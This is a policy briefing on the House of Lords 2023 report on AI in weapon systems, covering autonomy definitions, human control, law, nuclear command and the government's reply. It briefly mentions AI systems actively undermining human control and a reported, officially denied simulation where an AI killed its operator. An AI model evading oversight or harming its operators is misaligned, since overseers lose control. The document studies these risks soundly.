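# House of Lords Library briefing on the Lords committee report on AI in weapon systems

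## The Library, the committee and its inquiry in 2023

A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, a report on autonomous weapons, on 1 December 2023. The report contains 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The House of Lords Library, the research service for members of the chamber, covers committee reports like this one in briefings that are also open to the public. Little Library coverage of the weapons report could be traced. In January 2026, the Library listed the report and the government's reply as further reading in a briefing about autonomous AI. The text of any Library article solely about the weapons report was not available to consult.

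The report matters mainly because the Ministry of Defence was planning to use AI widely without a working definition of autonomous weapons, the use that caused the most alarm. The ministry's 2022 strategy covered everything from office work to combat. A Lords committee cannot compel ministers to act, but it can question them in public, and the government responds to its recommendations in writing. The inquiry therefore put on record which commitments the ministry would and would not make about human control of weapons.

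### What the Library does

The House of Lords Library (2017) dates its present service to 1977. It works only for members of the Lords, and MPs have a separate library. Its staff write a briefing on every major item of business in the chamber and answer thousands of private enquiries a year, from book requests to papers written on request. The Library publishes the briefings online, but according to its *Research Briefings* page, the authors will discuss them only with members and their staff.

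A debate briefing is for a peer who may have to speak on an unfamiliar subject. It covers the subject, its progress in Parliament and recent developments. The House of Lords Library also runs a series of articles called In Focus, some of which cover a single committee report. One describes the Lords Constitution Committee's November 2025 report on the rule of law, including the concerns that prompted the inquiry, the questions the committee examined, its recommendations and the government's reply of February 2026. Articles can appear long after the report they describe. In late 2024 the Library was featuring an article on a February 2024 report about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Because of the delay, the author could add that a new government had since promised legislation.

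The January 2026 briefing shows how the Library handles a subject close to autonomous weapons. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had sat on the weapons committee, had put down a question for a short debate on 8 January. He asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about systems that might evade human oversight. The briefing the Library produced in response takes fifteen minutes to read and has 44 references. It describes two ways of losing control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions come too fast, are too opaque or seem too trustworthy to question. In the active kind, the system itself undermines human control. The briefing then describes British policy and the proposals of four outside organisations, and ends with the reading list.

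The body of that briefing mentions weapons once, as an example of something that would be dangerous for an AI to control. It gives a reference for the committee's conclusions about weapons but doesn't summarise them. This is unfortunate because an operator who approves targets faster than anyone could assess them would be a fair example of passive loss of control, and the committee had spent most of a year on such problems.

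The Library also makes no recommendations of its own in the briefing. It attributes each proposal to the organisation that made it, and where experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, it reports the disagreement without taking a side. The members of a select committee, by contrast, are legislators who question witnesses and then agree a text that takes a position. On the definition of an autonomous weapon, for instance, a Library author would set out the ministry's reasons for not having one and the committee's reasons for wanting one, whereas the committee told the ministry to adopt one.

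No speaker in the April 2024 Lords debate on the weapons report mentioned a Library briefing on it, judging by the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), which republishes the official record. Peers may still have used one without saying so.

### The weapons, the law and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can carry out some or all of the steps of finding, selecting and attacking a target without a human acting at each step. Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* put the threshold at "little or no human intervention". That wording is vague, but there is no single accepted definition, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a plain-language summary of the report.

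Phalanx, a gun system that protects most of the Royal Navy's major ships from incoming missiles, shows why the definition of an autonomous weapon matters. The crew can operate it by hand or leave it to identify targets and open fire by itself. A broad definition would therefore include Phalanx, though few people want to take it away. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member of the committee, recalled in the debate that members had asked witnesses from the campaign Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, and that the witnesses had replied that their case did not apply to it. However, a definition that requires something like human understanding would not cover any existing weapon.

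International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons, whatever they are called. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and not to attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Both duties require judgement about the particular situation. Much of the debate over AWS is about whether commanders can still exercise that judgement when they send out a machine that chooses its own targets, and who is responsible for the result if they cannot.

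States have discussed the question mostly in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. Progress there has been slow. In *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence in November 2026, Overton (2026) counted 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

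### The 2018 warning

Peers had already argued with the ministry about definitions in 2018. That April, a different committee, the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a general survey of AI in areas from healthcare to transport. Airforce Technology reported that the report drew on more than 200 witnesses over ten months. Weapons were one subject among many, but Lord Holmes of Richmond, who worked on the report, recalled that of all the lines the committee offered the press, the one journalists wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity".

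The 2018 committee had objected to the wording of the United Kingdom's definition of an autonomous system. At the time, the definition covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that searched an area and attacked whatever matched a stored image of a tank would not qualify, because it would not understand what its commander was trying to achieve. *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by the disarmament group Article 36, described the British definition as science fiction, far from what most other states were discussing.

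The peers called the government's definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and gave the government eight months to bring it into line. PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’* reported their complaint that it differed from the definitions used by most other NATO members, including the United States. Johnston (2018), in *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*, also highlighted their warning that Britain risked "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

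The ministry eventually stopped relying on the demanding definition, though not in the way the peers had asked, and it is unclear exactly when. By December 2023 it had no operational definition of AWS, which it defended by saying that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". Having no definition was about as convenient for the government as the old wording. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the weapons committee, pointed out that it let the government say it neither had fully autonomous systems nor intended to develop them, though nobody outside the ministry could tell exactly what that assurance ruled out.

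### The inquiry

The weapons committee was Clement-Jones's idea. The House set it up on 31 January 2023 as a special inquiry committee, a temporary body with one subject, and told it to report by the end of November. Its chair was Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer without a party) who had earlier spent much time with the House of Commons defence committee. Lisvane wrote in PoliticsHome during the inquiry that the first obstacle to any international agreement was how to define an autonomous weapon system.

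The committee had 13 members, from the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat benches, the crossbenches and the bishops. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists all 13 as present on 7 September 2023: Lisvane, Clement-Jones, Fairfax, Hamilton, Lord Browne of Ladyton, the Bishop of Coventry, Baroness Doocey, Lord Grocott, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, Lord Houghton of Richmond, Lord Mitchell, Lord Sarfraz and Lord Triesman. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent had been a member in April but had to give up her place because of her work on the Labour front bench. A year later she answered the debate on the report for the opposition.

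Professor Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge served as specialist advisers on the technology. Calder also appeared as a witness in a session on accountability. Cathy Adams, a staff lawyer, advised members on international humanitarian law (IHL).

The committee began hearing evidence in March. It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), a commentary by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had sent in one of the submissions. At an early session, Clement-Jones asked Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office a broad opening question about the greatest benefits and worries. The panel on 20 April included Courtney Bowman of Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, and Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy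 at King's College London. Another witness, Laura Nolan, was a software engineer who had built systems she considered autonomous, but never weapons. By the end of its thirteenth session, in September, the committee had asked 190 numbered questions. The ministry's witnesses at that session were James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, a lieutenant general and a senior civil servant.

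Some of the most pointed evidence was about the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons. Lord Browne later reminded the House what two academic witnesses had said. Professor Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had said that the lack of precision was creating damaging ambiguity between governments. Professor Taddeo worried that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons and never describe them as such. Taddeo's argument is more awkward for the ministry, which feared that hostile states would exploit a definition, because they can also exploit the lack of one.

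Members also planned visits to research establishments in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh. The armed forces hosted them at the Permanent Joint Headquarters in Northwood, outside London, where Clement-Jones said they learned a huge amount. The committee found it harder to get reliable information about failures. During the inquiry, newspapers reported that an American AI system being tested in a simulator had killed its operator and then blown itself up. The committee asked the United States, which said this had never happened. Hamilton was not sure whether to believe the answer. Either way, he thought it a shame that armed forces apparently do not share what they learn from accidents, as airlines do.

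The committee had less than a year to report, so it kept to lethal weapons. It left out cyberattacks, disinformation and other hostile acts short of open war, which soldiers call the grey zone. Houghton thought the use of AI in the grey zone was far less regulated than on the battlefield and a greater threat to the British way of life.

### Complaints from both sides

Drone Wars UK criticised the committee's membership. It wrote that the members all came from "the core of the UK's political and military establishment", and that some at times seemed to struggle with the technical ideas. In its view, such a group was never remotely likely to tell the government not to build weapons that use AI.

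The point about background is largely right. Browne had been defence secretary, Houghton had been the professional head of the armed forces, and Hamilton had once been responsible for some of the ministry's buying, though the bishop came from outside the defence establishment. A couple of members more or less conceded that the committee's technical grasp was limited. Hodgson thanked better-informed colleagues for their patience with "people like me". Mitchell admitted that Nvidia, whose chips much of modern AI runs on, got a single footnote in the report, and that Anduril, a Californian maker of AI-guided attack drones, "did not cross our radar". He blamed the pace of events, but that only partly excuses the report, since Nvidia's chips were already central to AI while the committee was sitting.

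Houghton thought many of the witnesses were too negative. He told the House that some were "technical doom-mongers" and that others seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle. Hamilton, too, could not understand why so many people from Stop Killer Robots had appeared. Houghton had interests to declare as an adviser to three companies hoping to use AI in defence, and the witnesses also included Palantir and the ministry's own leadership, so they were not all negative. He made a better point about the technical evidence, which differed so widely on the size and timing of the risks that members always felt they might have missed "some killer fact".

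Both sides had feared a worse report. Drone Wars UK gave the committee credit for doubting the advantages that enthusiasts claim for autonomous weapons, and thought campaigners would find the report useful. Hamilton had worried that his colleagues would want to regulate the technology out of existence. He signed the report, but told the House that he expected nothing to come of the committee's hopes for international law.

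## What the report recommended in December 2023

The committee accepted that autonomous weapons could be faster, more efficient and more accurate than existing ones, and that this might reduce casualties. It did not ask the government to keep AI out of weapons. But it complained that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The ministry had promised in 2022 to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" and had not shown how. Many of the 36 conclusions and recommendations, which the UK government reprinted in its response, therefore ask for something the ministry could publish or demonstrate to Parliament.

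The evidence for the benefits was fairly thin. In the hearing transcripts, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (House of Lords, 2023), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said military planners hope AWS will react faster than people, work where radio links fail, keep going without fatigue, hit more precisely and operate together in large numbers. Ovink, the UN disarmament official, had already told the same hearing that nobody had yet demonstrated the gains in accuracy. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the House of Lords hearing on 23 March that even real precision can endanger some civilians as well as protect others. A commander with a more accurate weapon can lawfully hit a target that used to be off limits because too many civilians were nearby, which harms the few who are still too close.

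The committee wanted the ministry to compare AWS with human-operated weapons, including the mistakes people make with them. That seems right, since Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had complained that enthusiasts compare bad human decisions with hypothetically good machine ones.

### Two definitions

The committee told the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". A "fully" autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target.

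The committee's wording for full autonomy is close to the US Defense Department's. Palantir had recommended the American definition in its written evidence, while admitting that the definition seemed to neglect semi-autonomous weapons that raise many of the same problems. The committee's other category covers those weapons. The committee reasoned that autonomy lies on a spectrum and can be present in one critical function but absent from another. A weapon might find and classify targets by itself but wait for a person before firing. The ministry's own 2022 strategy also used a spectrum, with five levels running from human operation to a system that makes independent decisions within goals people have set. The UK Parliament summary reproduces it.

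The committee also thought that Britain could not make meaningful policy on AWS or take a full part in international talks without a definition. At the first hearing, Lord Browne had put it to witnesses that the Americans, NATO, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all had definitions, and that legislators had to start somewhere. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records one speaker comparing regulating AWS without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

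Lubell had advised against hurrying to adopt a definition. He told the House of Lords hearing that most definitions would include weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as the radar-seeking missiles of the 1980s. He also said they focus on autonomy when the concern is AI. A landmine is autonomous but not intelligent, while an AI system under human supervision may raise every problem the committee cared about. Autonomy also usually belongs to one function rather than a whole weapon, and the field moves so fast that a fixed definition would soon miss things. He preferred general principles that would apply to any system at any stage of targeting, whatever it was called.

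The committee's two definitions answer some of these concerns. They treat each function separately, so they can describe a weapon that is autonomous only in recognising its target. Covering old weapons isn't a serious problem. Hinds said the ICRC's definition already covers landmines and the air defences of warships, because a definition only identifies what needs rules, and bans would apply to much smaller groups within it. But "varying degrees" of autonomy has no lower limit, so the partial category might include almost any guided missile. Neither definition clearly covers a case described by Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, in which software picks out a target from intelligence data and an ordinary fighter jet attacks it, because the software is not obviously a weapon and the jet is not autonomous.

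Lubell conceded that a treaty on a particular class of weapons would have to define the class. Since the committee wanted an international agreement, this seems to support its case for definitions, though other witnesses weakened the point. Christopher King, who heads the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN's disarmament office, told the House of Lords hearing on 15 June that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no technical definition of a nuclear weapon and that enforcement had not suffered. The better argument for the committee's definitions is domestic. Unlike Lubell's principles, which would still be useful, they would give some meaning to the ministry's assurances about fully autonomous weapons.

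### Human control from design to deployment

The committee wanted the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, especially the selection and attacking of targets. It gave a moral reason, that people should still decide about the use of force, and a legal one, that nobody can hold a machine to account.

The recommendations start at the design stage because an operator inherits other people's choices. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the House of Lords hearing on 29 June that developers select the data, label it and set the boundary at which software counts something as a target. If they move the boundary, the system may fail to recognise a child as someone to protect, or miss a real threat. Two people labelling the same data may each report 80% accuracy and mean different things by it. An operator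 in the field is unlikely to notice any of this.

Last-moment supervision is also weaker than it sounds. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, told the House of Lords hearing on 25 May that it was irresponsible to make people decide alongside machines that act in less than a second. People who have relied on automation through long quiet periods are unprepared when something dangerous happens. Software engineer Laura Nolan called watching a mostly reliable machine one of the most boring jobs there is. She admitted that a week earlier she had put a bug into her own code by accepting a correction from ChatGPT.

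Nolan also retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two navy pilots were ferrying aircraft to another base and doing a training exercise on the way. One selected a tube loaded with a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system detected that something was blocking the tube, switched to another one, and launched a live missile. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the system had no information that the flight was an exercise.

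If people cannot always step in at the end, they can control the machine earlier. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who leads research on human-machine teams in the Netherlands, called this prior control, in which a person thinks through what might happen and instructs the machine for each case before it sets off. Boulanin gave practical examples at the House of Lords hearing on 30 March. Designers can restrict the types of target. A commander can limit a drone to circling for ten minutes instead of three hours, or fence off an area and warn civilians to stay out, and can still keep a supervisor with the power to intervene.

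The committee found it hard to set a minimum level of human control because control can be exercised in so many ways. The level needed depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long the weapon is used. Automatic fire at missiles over open sea, where there should be no civilians, needs less supervision than a search for fighters in a city. The ministry called this "context-appropriate human involvement". Yusef objected that the phrase left unclear which contexts it meant, who decides what is appropriate and how anyone would check. Lubell accepted the phrase but said he could describe 20 contexts in which it might mean something different each time.

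The committee noted the ministry's phrase but went further, recommending that every AI-enabled AWS the government deploys should have "meaningful human control", so that someone is clearly accountable for its use. The weakest part of the report is that it did not say how much control would be meaningful, so a ministry could accept the wording and carry on as before. A few worked examples, such as a ship's gun or a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, would have given ministers something definite to accept or reject.

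The report recommended training operators to understand how a system works and where its limits are, and to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". Their training should also cover the law and their part in complying with it. The capacity to override has to come from the system's design. Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House described targeting software that freezes until the operator declares whether the target is lawful. This gives operators time, but does little to reduce the temptation to click yes.

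### How the law applies to a machine's choice of target

The IHL duty to distinguish fighters from civilians is easiest to follow when the target is a tank or an incoming missile, because its military status is stable. A person's status can change suddenly, since a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight immediately gains legal protection. Lubell said that the systems of early 2023 could not tell a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle from a sniper about to shoot, or a short soldier with a gun from a child with a toy.

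Proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, is harder for a machine to judge. Software can already estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the commander's wider plans. Nolan told the House of Lords hearing in June that a weapon processing images in the field has no access to those plans. Hinds added that legality depends on the commander's reasoning as well as the result. A machine's output cannot replace that reasoning. An attack that kills too many civilians can still be lawful if the commander weighed the available information in good faith and a reasonable commander would have made the same decision.

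Witnesses disagreed about whether this limit is one of present technology or of principle. Lubell thought it was technological. He argued that machines cannot strike the balance, so using them to do so is already illegal and no new law is necessary. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, argued that only humans can make such judgements, and that the idea of a machine doing so is arguably "philosophical nonsense". Lord Houghton replied that others think a silicon chip can do anything a human can, and that one could proceed cautiously until somebody proved it. The committee asked the government to demonstrate that its AWS would operate under enough human control to comply with IHL. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon, so the committee didn't need to settle the disagreement.

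Commanders also face the difficulty of foreseeing the effects of an attack whose exact target, time and place they did not choose. Lubell thought reliability mattered more than predictability here. A loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, may circle over an area until it detects an enemy radar. Nobody knows in advance which radar it will hit, or when, but its use may be lawful if it can only attack lawful targets and otherwise destroys itself. This reasoning works for radars but would be much less reassuring for a weapon that targets people, given what Lubell said about snipers and toy guns.

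Witnesses agreed with the committee that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but differed over whether existing procedures could identify the accountable person. Lubell regarded AI weapons as tools. After a suspected violation, investigators would ask whether the commander misused the weapon, a part failed, or the software was at fault. If they could not explain the failure, the armed forces would have to withdraw the weapon, and anyone who kept using it would be responsible. Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo told the committee that AI was more than a new tool, calling it "a form of agency" that interacts with its surroundings and learns from them. Hinds also saw a gap in criminal law, because most legal systems require intent and a learning system may do something that no person intended.

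### Article 36 reviews

An Article 36 review, named after an article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, establishes whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Boulanin explained that reviewers check the weapon against treaties on particular arms, such as chemical weapons or blinding lasers, and then against the general rules. If it passes, they usually recommend conditions for its lawful use, which help shape the rules of engagement.

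The review procedure suits a weapon that stays the same. Boulanin distinguished a system that adapts in ways its programmers specified, such as responding differently when civilians are present, from one that keeps taking in data and changing its own settings. The second kind would need a new review, since what it had learned might have made its effects indiscriminate. Yusef observed that after enough updates, it is no longer the weapon the lawyers reviewed. Boulanin thought a lawful version would probably gather data during a mission and then be tested and assessed again before its next use.

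Ovink said that the same test on such a system may give a different result each time. Afina therefore wanted auditing to continue for as long as the system was in service.

The committee asked the government to demonstrate to Parliament that it had an effective review system for AI-enabled AWS, including thresholds that would trigger a new review. The thresholds matter most because, without them, whoever updates the software also decides whether the update is significant enough for legal review. It was harder to ask the government to publish its reviews, as no law obliges states to disclose them and most don't. Boulanin could not point to any recent review of an autonomous weapon, though he assumed that the Phalanx gun and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that targets radars, had been reviewed.

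### An international instrument

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal AWS and wanted Britain to help lead the effort. States would agree the criteria a system must meet to comply with IHL and prohibit systems that did not meet them. The committee left open whether the instrument should be a binding treaty or a non-binding document that clarifies existing law.

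Hinds had made the case for a treaty at the House of Lords hearing in March. The ICRC wanted to ban AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict or explain, along with those that target human beings. For other AWS, it proposed limits on the type of target, the duration and area of use, and the presence of civilians, and wanted a human supervisor able to switch the weapon off. States had argued for nearly ten years about what existing law required of AWS, and Hinds took that as proof that they needed more specific rules.

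Lubell was uneasy about asking for new law at all, because doing so implies a gap in the present law that others could exploit during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. He also expected a treaty to repeat phrases like "context-appropriate human involvement" without explaining them. Lord Hamilton raised the usual objection that Russia would ignore the rules and British troops would be at a disadvantage. Hinds answered that IHL has never depended on the enemy's compliance, and that some treaties, such as the ban on anti-personnel mines, have worked without every state joining.

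The committee could support both sides by leaving the instrument's form open, but this left it somewhat unclear what the instrument would add. Using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already illegal, so a ban on "non-compliant" systems changes little by itself. Yusef made the same complaint about draft articles that Britain had co-sponsored in Geneva, which she thought amounted to saying that illegal weapons are illegal. The useful part of the recommendation is the agreement on criteria, which Lubell and Hinds both wanted in some form.

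### Nuclear weapons

Leaders use nuclear command, control and communications systems to receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. The committee accepted that AI could make these systems more effective. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, told the House of Lords hearing in June that an American president has around 30 minutes to respond to a Russian land-based missile and perhaps 15 if it comes from a submarine. Software that sorts the incoming information faster might help the president use that time better.

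The committee feared that faster systems would leave less time to decide and so increase misunderstanding between nuclear states. It also feared that AI could encourage arms races or push a crisis towards nuclear use, deliberately or by accident. An enemy might hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and officials might treat its output as fact when it is only a statistical correlation. King added that attackers could use AI to fake the signs of a nuclear strike in an early warning system, which might tempt a government to launch its weapons before they were destroyed. He thought it extremely dangerous to authorise a machine in advance to launch nuclear weapons.

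The committee asked the government to lead international efforts towards a prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This goes well beyond a bill then before the US Congress, which aimed to ban machines from launching missiles. It would presumably also rule out AI that helps analysts read radar or satellite data, which the committee had just recognised as a benefit. The evidence was much stronger against automated launch than against such assistance. Lord Lisvane seemed to object to AI making decisions rather than informing them. He told Army Technology that AI might contribute to the intelligence leaders receive, and warned of the risks of "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence".

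Any ban would be hard to verify. Johnson also reported that opponents of the US bill argued America would lose its bargaining power with Russia and China if it gave up the technology first. King still saw value in a political commitment by all the nuclear states, and suggested seeking one at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Testing, money and scrutiny

The committee concluded that testing an AWS against every situation it might meet "may be impossible". It asked for standards covering data quality, transparency, resilience and how people and machines work together. Hamilton had suggested at the House of Lords hearing in May that only a war would show whether such weapons worked. Calder, the committee's adviser, more or less agreed that no test replaces real use, and van Diggelen pointed out that an enemy will deliberately do things the system has never encountered.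 He recommended red teaming, in which outsiders look for situations the developers missed.

Data from real fighting is scarce, and suppliers may not let the ministry inspect their training data. The committee wanted data-sharing agreements with allies, continuous audits and, where appropriate, independent certification of datasets. It also asked for better protection of British systems against interference. It wanted "deterrence by denial" (making attacks unlikely to succeed) against terrorists who might build autonomous weapon systems from commercial drones and open-source software.

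Witnesses had described the Ministry of Defence's procurement as unaccountable, overly bureaucratic and short of expertise in software and data. The committee proposed that an independent group of experienced executives overhaul how the ministry buys AI. Each system would have clear criteria, regular outside audits after deployment and support from the manufacturer throughout its life. If this required revolutionary change, the committee wrote, "so be it; but time is short". Because of civil service grades, the ministry paid AI specialists around half of what companies offered. The committee suggested new pay scales or secondments from industry, partly because officials who don't understand AI cannot question the people selling it.

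There were no figures for the ministry's spending on AI, so nobody outside it could tell whether it was spending the right amount. The committee asked the ministry to include annual AI spending in its regular statistics. It also rejected the ministry's claim that transparency was central to its approach, saying it had "not found this yet to be the case". It recommended that the ministry's AI ethics panel publish its membership, agendas and minutes, and that the panel's remit expand at once to cover AWS and the practice of ethics in armed conflict. It also wanted ministers to engage with the public, and Parliament to have the time and information to examine the policy. The committee accepted that some of that information was sensitive, but said there were established ways of handling it and that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability".

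## The government's reply and the Lords debate, February to April 2024

The government replied to the committee in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024) dates the reply to 21 February, while the UK government website gives 19 February. Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* wrongly puts it in late March.

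The ministry wrote that "Proceed with caution" already described its own approach. It then refused the requests that would have constrained it most: a definition, a swift international agreement and a ban on AI in nuclear command. Peers debated the report and the reply for less than two hours on Friday 19 April (Hansard, 2024). The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, spoke for the government. The motion only invited the House to take note of the report, so it did not require a vote on the disputes.

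### The refusal to define autonomous weapons

The ministry said it respected the committee's argument but would not adopt an official definition "at this time", mainly because it saw a strong tendency in the international debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It accepted that the committee had no such plan, but thought a ban would threaten British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. It also thought adversaries would use legal pressure to hold back British research while continuing their own.

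The other, technical objection was that the committee's definitions describe what a system can do, regardless of the controls on its use. A ban based on them might therefore cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coordinates Stop Killer Robots, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June 2023 about sentry guns on the Korean border that can target people autonomously, although nobody currently uses them in that mode. The committee's wording would probably cover those guns even with the autonomous mode off. This is a good reason to reword the definition, perhaps to refer to how a weapon is set up for use, rather than to go without one.

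Lord Browne thought the committee had allowed for the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons. He thought a lasting definition would be best, but even a provisional one would show the government's current thinking, and ministers could change it as the technology changed. Without one, outsiders had to guess at the government's position. They understood that it used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that definition relies on terms such as "goals" and "parameters" that it leaves undefined. Browne told ministers that complexity "should not be a refuge but a rebuke". Lord Holmes, who agreed with nearly all of the report, said it was difficult to plan a strategy for something without meaningfully defining it. He compared the attempt to nailing gelignite to a wall, and asked Minto to reopen the question.

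Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, was "relaxed" about the refusal because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. That worry is fair for a treaty, which takes years to amend, but less convincing for a working definition that the ministry could rewrite at any time.

Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework instead if it found a definition unhelpful. Minto didn't take up the idea. He said that IHL already governed these weapons, so defining them would not make their use any more lawful, and that states that ignored the law could use a definition against those that obeyed it.

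The ministry had sounded less worried about adopting a definition in September 2023. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the American definition was helpful, and that Britain and the United States had referred to it in a joint submission to the UN earlier that year. Paul Lincoln, one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants, said a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining. It is hard to see why Britain could safely cite the American definition at the UN but could not safely adopt a very similar one.

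### Would the definition cover Phalanx?

The Phalanx naval gun is a useful test of what the committee's definition would change. No speaker in the debate applied the definition to it, so what follows is this report's analysis, not the stated view of the committee or the government.

Lord Hamilton told the House he would be surprised if crews were not using the gun's automatic mode against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In that mode the gun finds its own targets and fires on them, which is roughly what the committee meant by full autonomy. The only doubt is whether this counts as "lethal force", a term in the committee's definition.

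If "lethal force" means force directed at people, shooting down a missile with nobody in it does not count, but shooting down an aircraft might. At a hearing of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in April 2023, Hamilton pointed out to Verity Coyle of Amnesty International that an attacking aircraft would have a human being in it. When the chair pressed Coyle on whether she would ban Phalanx, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." If "lethal force" means force capable of killing, Phalanx is fully autonomous whatever it shoots at, and the Royal Navy has had a fully autonomous weapon all along. This second reading seems more natural, because the definition does not mention the target.

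Yet Minto told peers that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. He could say so because the ministry counts a person switching a weapon on as human involvement, whereas the committee's definition concerns what happens after activation. Cartlidge had explained in September that the Phalanx gun is not fully autonomous because somebody has to switch it on, after the commanding officer has decided that the situation justifies it. He said it would be fully autonomous if it could switch itself on and engage without a person. Lincoln added that people had programmed the scenarios in which it would fire.

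As the ministry interprets it, the assurance rules out very little, since a person designs, programs and switches on almost any weapon. At the same hearing, Lord Fairfax described an enemy attack by a swarm of 100,000 small drones, in which a British officer released a defensive swarm that then made its own decisions. He asked whether the order to release it would be enough human involvement. Cartlidge called the case hypothetical, but said that a swarm kept within tight parameters would arguably be acceptable so long as it was not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that his drones were fully autonomous once released. Lincoln returned to the parameters in their design, and neither witness said that such a swarm would be ruled out.

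Calling Phalanx fully autonomous would not oblige the Navy to give it up. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the inquiry that air defence systems had protected British forces within set limits for decades. Moyes agreed that missile defence works like an autonomous weapon, but he thought its users controlled it effectively and did not want to ban it. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, put Phalanx in a separate class of weapons that sense and react to military objects. He contrasted this with a possible use of MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells. Sharkey said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, MANTIS could also locate where a shell came from, and a weapon that automatically fired back at that spot might hit the middle of a village. His distinction would protect the Navy's gun from a ban better than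 the ministry's does, because it depends on what the weapon attacks and what it might hit by mistake. However, Coyle's answer about crewed aircraft suggests that the ministry had reason to worry about a wider ban.

### Human involvement and human control

The committee had asked the government to commit to meaningful human control in every AI-enabled AWS it deploys. The ministry replied that it had already done so "through context-appropriate human involvement". Minto went further and said the ministry would always have such involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control", though meaningful control does not obviously follow from involvement.

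The ministry uses "involvement" to mean authorised and qualified people using their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system at any point in its life. Before a weapon is in use, this includes setting policy, testing the system and training its operators. During use, people follow targeting procedures, set the system's limits and monitor it. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the software. The type and timing of involvement depend on the situation. An engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than is appropriate in a complex urban environment.

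The contrast is sensible, and the committee's reasoning was similar, but it gives little guidance to an officer fighting in the city. The ministry did not say whether a person there would have to approve each target or could set a boundary and a time limit and then let the weapon search.

The government stated a commitment to meaningful human control, as the committee had requested, and Lord Lisvane welcomed it. The committee had also wanted human control at every stage, particularly when a weapon selects and attacks targets. The reply falls short of this because an engineer's decision years earlier counts as human involvement, and the ministry set no minimum for involvement at the moment of attack, although the committee had not set one either.

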